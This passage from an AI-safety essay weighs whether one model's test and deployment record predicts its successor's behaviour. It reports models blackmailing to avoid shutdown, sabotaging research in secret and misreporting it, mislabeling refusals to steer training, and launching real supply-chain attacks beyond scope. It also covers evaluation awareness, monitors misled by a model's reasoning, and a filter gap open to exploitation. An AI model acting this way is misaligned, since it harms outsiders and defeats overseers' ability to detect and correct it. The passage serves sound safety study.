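Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found MIRI, has long argued that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the "first critical try". (To align an AI is to give it the aims its developers intend.) *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, says that people will have to solve the problem too early, though it doesn't claim that the problem is impossible. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile mathematical function in their processing units, until researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked far better. Yudkowsky fears that the first critical try will come while alignment methods are still at a similarly fragile stage.

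In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can test their methods only before, since nobody would survive a failed test afterwards, but the methods have to work afterwards. An online supplement to the book, quoted in a comment on Barak's review, compares this to choosing a dictator. If you made your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power, his good conduct would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Developers could try to trick an AI into thinking that it had a real chance to take over, but they would have to rely on untested theories about its mind to judge whether it was fooled and whether a stronger AI would react in the same way.

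*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that having only one try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because you won't learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real thing. Carlsmith takes the core of the concern to be that AI might not allow this kind of practice.

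Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. One of its examples is the Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Experience with earlier probes brought the mission close to success, but even with vacuum chambers and an excellent grasp of the physics, NASA couldn't reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity on the ground.

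Being able to correct mistakes later doesn't remove the problem either. Engineers could update the Viking 1 lander's software by radio while it was on Mars, and in 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another. A plan to fix a misaligned AI model by retraining it has a similar weakness if the model can resist retraining.

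Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had complained that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand. The 2026 essay plainly rejects the second claim. Several commenters on *Irretrievability* conclude that the real dispute is whether we can learn *enough*. One also points out that in a war both sides get only one try, and one of them usually wins. Having a single try doesn't by itself make failure likely, so Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on separate arguments that alignment is very hard.

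Success on the first critical try would also have to be repeated with every stronger model. Another commenter notes that the risk from each must fall fast enough for the total to stay small. If the first such model had a 1 in 2 chance of causing catastrophe, the next 1 in 3, the next 1 in 4 and so on, the chance of surviving nine of them would be

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \cdots \times \frac{9}{10} = \frac{1}{10},$$

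and it would keep falling towards zero. If the risk halved each time instead, the chance of survival would never drop below about 29%. Developers therefore have to learn quickly from each success, as well as from their earlier, harmless failures.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI practices iterative deployment, releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using what goes wrong with one to make the next safer. Barak defends this approach by rejecting the sharp line between before and after AI becomes dangerous. AI capabilities have grown quickly but continuously, and different skills have passed the human level at different times, so there may never be a single day when the danger begins.

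On this view, a long series of Bobs come between the mock dictator and the real one. They work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as actual mayors and governors, with real power at each stage. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely.

An AI with bad aims could also do plenty of harm before it was able to take over the world. If it controlled a fair-sized company, for example, it could use the company for its own ends. To leave no warning, it would have to pass up such chances and keep behaving well so that a later model could take over. Barak sees no good reason to expect such loyalty between models, particularly those made by competing companies. With many copies in use, some would probably act too early and get caught. Meanwhile,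 people would be using AI to strengthen their defences and study how to control the next generation.

Barak expects an AI that could cause extinction to come only after much smaller disasters. If that is right, the absence of such disasters is meaningful evidence that extinction isn't close. Barak still allows for a bad outcome, in which failures grow steadily larger while people explain them away and humanity misses all of its many chances to change course. Christiano similarly expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about which alignment methods work.

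Carlsmith suggests aiming to avoid the critical try by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. Any failure by one AI would then be survivable, and experience would remain a useful guide. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender. People would then depend on many powerful AI systems neither cooperating against them nor seizing power separately at about the same time. Each system's own record would provide little evidence about whether the systems would do either.

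The case that society will adapt relies less on understanding the models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Since they also expect powerful models to remain widely available, they want to make society more resilient and treat alignment as only one of several defences.

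If Kapoor and colleagues are right, institutions will give models new permissions slowly, even though new abilities may arrive suddenly. A hospital or a bank will take years to hand important decisions to a model, and can stop if something goes wrong. This is a good reason to expect warning of many accidents, but it is less reassuring about use inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research at once. Barak agrees that a future with only internal deployment and no competition between companies would be risky.

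### The premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the order of events. Barak expects models to develop hidden aims while they are still bad at hiding them, which means a low value of $q$. A reply to the review describes a less favourable case, in which every deceptive model above some level of ability can avoid detection, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only deceptive models below the first level, but their methods would have to work on models all the way up to the second. The most relevant models to study would be those just below the first level, which would also be the hardest to catch. Barak accepts that deception is among the hardest things to study, but expects to learn something useful from current models.

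The two sides also disagree about whether an AI would take a gamble. Another commenter on Barak's review imagines an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance is 23%. For 22 days it behaves perfectly. If its developers could convince it that its chances were five points better than they were, it would try on day 18. They might learn a great deal from this, but at an 18% risk of catastrophe. Less patient AI systems would give earlier and safer warnings. Barak's point about many copies helps here only if the copies make different decisions, and copies with the same weights and information might all wait for the same day.

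Whether people would act on a warning depends partly on companies. The coauthor who expected bad behaviour to vanish from the measurements also thinks developers already tolerate more misbehaviour from a model that is useful enough, citing OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. If so, visible failures won't necessarily lead to better methods.

Even a gradual change can be too fast to learn from. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but the French still had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line, the border fortifications they had begun in 1929. In a reply to Barak, an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, expects progress to be fairly continuous but too fast for an AI to seize its company's data centre and be caught before another succeeds permanently.

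The fastest progress would come from AI systems that improved their successors without human help. Barak doubts that this would produce a sudden jump, because better hardware takes time to build and each generation would have to use much less computing power than the last. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

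Barak also expects useful gaps in time between one level of ability and the next. In 2025, Barak cited measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that this length grows roughly fourfold a year. On such a trend, AI would match a leading human hacker first, a leading hacking team some time later, and the most capable governments some time after that. Developers could learn something at each stage, but they would have to be quick, because a developer who took a year to understand one model's failures would by then face models that handle tasks about four times as long.

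## Experiments that compare one model with the next

Researchers can test whether one model's behaviour predicts the next one's by giving both models the same task many times and counting how often each misbehaves. In an experiment, they can change the model without changing anything else, whereas in deployment the users, tasks and permissions change too. Nobody can yet test the harder question of whether models will learn to hide bad aims before people catch them.

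### Failures that faded and failures that appeared

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aim against the instructions of the people it works for. The researchers put models from several companies in invented situations where the models could do serious harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

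A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, blackmailed nobody in the original scenario. This progress is weaker evidence about other situations, because Anthropic knew which behaviour it was trying to remove.

Lynch and colleagues then looked for other failures by testing models in new invented situations, with an AI model playing the users and coworkers. Some agents secretly sabotaged research they objected to, and some helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment. Others knowingly gave false grades to another model's behaviour, or coached a hesitant employee to leak a safety result. In the sabotage test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, one other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did.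 In one transcript, Gemini disabled a training method, reported the run as a success, and admitted the change only under direct questioning.

Four successive versions of Claude Opus took three of these tests, with 20 runs each.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly blocked or altered an experiment without permission | 40% | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Altered records that could be evidence of fraud | 10% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
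| Sent confidential information outside the company | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |

None of the rates moves steadily in one direction. Opus 4.5 tampered with records in 2 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on its rate. The next version, Opus 4.6, tampered in 40% of its runs, which is above that bound. With so few runs, chance could explain part of that gap. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall from 65% to 10% in the first row, since two models with the same true rate would differ by that much in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

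These failures are new to the research, but earlier models might have done the same things if anyone had tested them. The published rates cover only recent models. Lynch and colleagues refined each scenario by trying it repeatedly on a few models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a later model may score lower simply because nobody tailored the scenario to it. They also warn that 20 runs are enough to establish that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models.

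The grading experiment is easier to interpret. Each model read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and labeled whether that other model had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use the label to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label 62% of the time, Opus 4.7 83% and Opus 4.8 74%. When the prompt said the label would have the opposite effect, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3%.

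The test settings mattered as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.8's error rate rose from 50% when the researchers let it finish its reasoning, and a stricter definition of compliance cut the rate to between 7% and 23% for most of the Claude models. Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, so a grader with this bias could also lower the detection probability in a deployment record.

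### A real incident, replayed with other models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that it ran these tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

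In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as invented characters in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode to find out why it happened. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let the model continue from there, while another AI model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real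 person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that a real person would be harmed.

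A record of conversations is hard to apply to agents, because a model that reliably gives the right answer in a chat can still act differently in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to such tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

### Bounds that failed at the next model

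To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target. They counted how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
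| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 had no failures in 500 runs, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was more than ten times that bound. Each scenario ran five times, so the runs may not be independent. Counting only the 100 scenarios raises the bound to 3%, which Sol's rate still exceeded. The bound may well have been correct for GPT-5.5, but it didn't hold for the next model.

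The models' written reasoning suggests why. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 had sometimes prepared and tested an attack on an outsider without getting as far as delivering it. Its clean result was therefore at least partly due to a lack of skill or opportunity, and anyone who looked only at completed attempts would have missed the warning. (Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.)

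*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same test, found a similar rise across the three OpenAI models, from 0% to 6% to 29%. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions, it took them in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

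In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, since the tests cover different situations. If both are, a successor can be safer than its predecessor in some situations and less safe in others, and a developer who measures only one kind of misbehaviour could be wrong about whether another kind has become more or less common.

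### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to mention that they might be in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment, because the later models might just have been better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

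Evaluation awareness can make a clean test much less informative. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the runs in which it suspects nothing are evidence about how it would behave in real use. The table shows what 300 clean runs could establish, assuming they are independent.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Runs that count as evidence | 95% upper bound on misbehaviour when it suspects nothing |
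|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

These shares are illustrations. A researcher can't measure the true share just by reading a model's reasoning, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time, although it had rarely raised the idea on its own. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

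A different suspicion, that its surroundings are simulated, can make a model look worse than it is, because the model may think that an attack would hurt nobody. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. So Astra's 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people, while the later Claude models' low rates may understate how often they would.

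But researchers can't dismiss every attack in a simulation on these grounds. Mythos 5 had concluded that real people were simulated, often for bad reasons. In the replays, for example, it often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that no human was there. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model finish its task. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, and recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

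An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps separate the two explanations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The model therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But the rate stayed fairly low, which suggests that recognition was not the only reason, unless the researchers suppressed it only partly.

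A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged most often and also mentioned a possible test most often. It sabotaged secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it raised the suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference too small to show an effect either way. A model might behave well only in tests it recognises because it is waiting for a better chance to misbehave, as in the treacherous turn, or merely because it has learned what testers like to see.

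### Predicting evaluation awareness from smaller models

If evaluation awareness grew predictably, a developer could forecast how much to discount the next model's test results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports predictable growth across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers used linear probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. They scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe's score was further from 0.5 in larger models, and this distance followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of model size multiplied it by the same amount.

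This would be useful if it held for the next generation, but the evidence is weak. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which had shown no such increase. They included only two sizes of Llama and one of GPT-OSS, so much of the trend comes from comparing different families. Changing the chat template for GPT-OSS also changed its score substantially.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family, using 11 models, and found no universal power law. As models grew within a family, the signal of evaluation awareness sometimes rose and fell, and sometimes only fell. Probes read the signal best in the late layers of small models and the early layers of large ones. Probing every model at the same depth could therefore make a shift in the signal's location look like a loss of awareness.

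*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models in its sample, from four families, distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally, with probe scores above 0.7. So the ability is common even in models much smaller than the leading ones. But Manek found that the signal was consistently stronger internally than in behaviour, and that the relationship between the two varied by family. Even a reliable forecast of what a larger model could recognise would therefore not be enough to predict how it would act.

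### Capability trends and behaviour trends

Forecasters have had more success with capabilities. METR's measurements of task length, which Barak cited, are the best-known example. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete in its own narrow set of tests was doubling every few months. Growth has sped up and recent models have exceeded the institute's earlier trends, so extending those trends would have predicted the right direction but too little growth.

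The same method predicts behaviour much less accurately. The first two Opus models interfered without authorisation in 40% and 65% of runs. A straight line through those rates predicts 90% for the third model, which interfered in 10%. In UK AISI's broader test, a line through the first two OpenAI models' rates predicts 14% for Astra, less than half the observed rate.

One probable reason is that developers push capabilities in a consistent direction but respond to misbehaviour after they discover it. Training that rewards finishing a task may also encourage new kinds of misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, from only indirect evidence, that something like this happened with Mythos 5, whose training may have favoured whatever reasoning allowed it to finish.

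Capability trends can still help predict some changes in behaviour, because a successor may overcome the practical obstacles that stopped its predecessor. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. The later Claude models show that a more capable successor doesn't have to behave worse, although it is unclear how much of their restraint would persist outside a test.

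### What carried over

The kinds of failure carried over from one model to the next better than their rates did. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often favoured the same arguments, but some of the models used them much more than others. A developer who finds a failure in one model therefore has good reason to look for it in the next. The absence of a failure is a weaker guide to the next model, as GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs showed, and an upper bound depends on such absences.

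The experiments also cover very few generations. UK AISI published its cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and its study of Astra only about five months apart. The Astra study covered just three OpenAI models, and the rate of attacks rose at both steps from one model to the next.

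## What has been recorded from models in use

Several organisations keep partial records of models in everyday use, and each counts something different. Nobody can choose the number of runs and read every transcript for these models, as researchers can in an experiment. Before applying the rule of three to any of these records, an analyst needs to know how likely a failure was to appear in it.

### Who keeps the record

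AI companies see the most of how models are used, because most conversations pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new and gives no total, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. The cases also leave out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch or who ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

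Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model by collecting its answers. This could be because their stricter safeguards work, because attackers had had less time with them, or because attackers found cheaper models good enough.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an AI agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. The catalogue began as part of METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report and listed 44 cases in June 2026. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from AI companies that shared them anonymously.

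The 44 incidents don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it considered cheating, and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe new models at release, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would contribute no incidents, so these counts can't be used to compare how often the two companies' agents misbehave. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

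For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. But the report discloses that any company could have withdrawn silently, and that the companies could redact information about themselves.

The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles by event, so a count of its entries partly measures news coverage. It labels an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was only plausible, and an AI model writes the explanations. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, treats Anthropic's August risk report as a single hazard, although Anthropic disclosed several separate failures in it. The entry also attributes the decision not to release Model 2 to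 safety concerns, but Anthropic gave Axios a different reason.

### Public use, internal use and testing

The events in these records happened in very different settings, and people often learned of them by luck.

| Setting | What happened | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Customers tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and surveillance | Its threat intelligence team investigated |
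| Contractors' access | A few contractors exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview outside their assigned work | An outsider tipped it off |
| Internal use | Unmonitored agents ran in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources | One of them deleted other people's jobs |
| Testing | Claude models broke into real systems during four security exercises | It searched old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |

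All four rows concern Anthropic, which has published more about its failures than most companies. In the internal case, an agent with an open-ended task started other agents without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic noticed because the damage was disruptive. Agents that did something less disruptive in the same cluster might have continued unnoticed.

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it gathered from public documents happened in real use, though not necessarily public use. Thirteen of them involved Mythos Preview, whose wider release Anthropic delayed.

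Evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so failures in testing are evidence about the model's own behaviour, whereas a record of public use covers the model together with its filters and monitors. For example, Anthropic calculates that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three test incidents it has studied in depth. Adding test failures to a count from public use would therefore exaggerate how often the deployed system fails, but leaving them out of an assessment would hide what happens if the filters don't work.

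### How missed events loosen a bound

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each task, and each failure has a detection probability $d$. A *recorded* failure then occurs with probability $pd$ per task. After $n$ tasks without a recorded failure, the rule of three puts a bound of $3/n$ on $pd$, so the bound on the true rate is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

If people notice one failure in ten, the bound is ten times looser, and it takes ten times as many tasks to restore it.

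Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's AI use suggests realistic values. According to the company's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, AI monitors read all the reasoning-based output from the most common agent software, but only a sample of other traffic, at rates from 25% down to 0.02%. A second stage removes false alarms before researchers read about 50 cases a week. In tests, this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. The table uses some of Anthropic's sampling rates and assumes that the whole process catches half the failures in the traffic it samples.

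| Share of traffic sampled | Detection probability | 95% upper bound after a million tasks with no recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 6 in a million |
| 25% | 12.5% | 24 in a million |
| 5% | 2.5% | 120 in a million |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 3,000 in a million |

These figures are for a failure that shows up in a single exchange. Monitors have more opportunities to catch a long scheme. If each exchange had an independent 2.5% chance of detection, an agent that misbehaved in 100 exchanges would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

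The formula also needs a known value of $d$. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor catches every failure, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it can't detect this kind of failure at all. A clean record would then have a probability of at least 10%, however often the system failed. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, that probability has to be below 5%, so no number of clean tasks can give a bound at that confidence level. Testing the monitor on known failures might fix this.

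### Anthropic's transcript searches

Anthropic's search for incidents in its own tests shows how difficult $d$ is to establish. The company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which models had gained access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out.

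In all four cases, a model had to break into a target in a fictional exercise and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. (The attack that the UK institute reported from its own tests was a separate event.) In another case, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

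After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four incidents shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches roughly half or more. A search that caught 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. At that detection rate, an upper bound on the failure rate based on seeing no failures would be about twice as high as with perfect detection. Even the 47% figure is generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. A search that starts with signs of internet access would also tend to miss sabotage that an agent carried out inside the company's own network.

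The wider search also shows how much an incident rate depends on what counts as exposure. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the 141,000 transcripts it had scanned. After the wider search, the total was four incidents involving seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the larger collection. The apparent rate was almost 3,000 times lower, even though Anthropic had found one more incident. Many of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, in which the model may have had no opportunity to attack anyone. The original 141,000 transcripts are closer to the right denominator, although they too include runs in which the model might never have tried to reach the internet.

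Incidents can also take months to detect. The earliest incident in the July report went undetected for about three months, and the January one for about seven. Anthropic did not yet know about the January incident when it published its first risk report in February. The most recent months of a record are therefore the least complete, and an assessor who expects similar delays shouldn't give those months full weight.

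Anthropic also changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and taken reckless actions to finish their tasks. A recorded incident can therefore still be misclassified.

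When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But the new offline monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or egregious recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classed it, based on that reasoning, as one where nothing real was at stake. This undermines the 92% figure for long schemes, because an excuse that misleads a monitor once may mislead it every time, in which case 100 chances to catch the model are little better than one.

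### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic accidentally ran something like an experiment on biological misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and that a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. No reviewer would therefore have seen a dangerous request at the time.

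Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and afterwards used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message from a human. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the problem. That left 62, which staff read themselves along with 30 randomly selected transcripts from red-teaming. None of these was a clear case of worrying misuse, but in a handful the person's purpose could have been either legitimate or harmful.

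If the review would have caught every case, the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 44 million per exchange. That number is misleading, because the intention to build a weapon belongs to a person, and one determined person might account for hundreds of exchanges. Counting people gives

$$\frac{3}{50{,}000} = 6 \text{ in } 100{,}000.$$

At this rate, up to 72,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users could be misusing the model. If Sonnet would have detected only half the cases, the upper limit rises to 144,000.

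The bound applies to people like these contractors, who had taken paid work through an outside vendor, rather than to ChatGPT's users. If one person in a million would seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, a random group of 50,000 people would include nobody like that about 95% of the time. The review would probably have found no problems even if the model would have given such a person everything they needed. For the same reason, the review is poor evidence about whether the filters are necessary.

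People who wanted dangerous help used other routes. The radio station WDBO reported in September that unnamed actors had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including by asking for help making a virus more harmful. The period of these attempts partly overlapped with the filter gap.

An attacker could have exploited the gap. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, many of which did little screening. A red-teaming role would have been good cover because red-teamers were supposed to ask for harmful answers. The review was also thinnest for red-teaming. If the 30 transcripts that staff read were a random sample of the 378, finding nothing wrong in them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts in the whole group.

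Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable for these contractors and the models they were using. But the company also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. As thezvi points out, someone who claims to have got past the filters may have found a route where they weren't running, rather than a clever prompt. This is the bad case for an assessor estimating the detection probability, because nobody can see a whole category of use and the size of the record no longer helps.

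### How quickly a misuse record can go out of date

In its misuse report, Anthropic describes attackers using Claude throughout an operation, where earlier attackers had used it as an assistant. Anthropic argues that the main danger is that Claude lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The company published its previous report of this kind in November 2025, so the public waited ten months for an update. The new cases end in August 2026.

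A forecast based on such a record can fail within months. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of computer break-ins a month in spring, and an analyst uses them to predict the autumn. If reports kept arriving at that average rate, chance would rarely push a month's total above about 230. But if more attackers learned to use AI agents over the summer, reports might reach 1,000 a month by autumn. The forecast would then fail even if the statistics were correct, because the analyst assumed that attackers would keep behaving as they had in spring.

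A rise like this wouldn't require a more capable model. Attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do, build software around it and find ways to make money, just as the Therac-25's operators had to get faster before they could trigger one of its faults. The quiet months after a model's release may partly reflect this learning, so treating them as evidence of safety may mean counting time before the most capable attackers had properly started. The problem is worse for an open-weight model because its developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

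### Minor incidents as precursors

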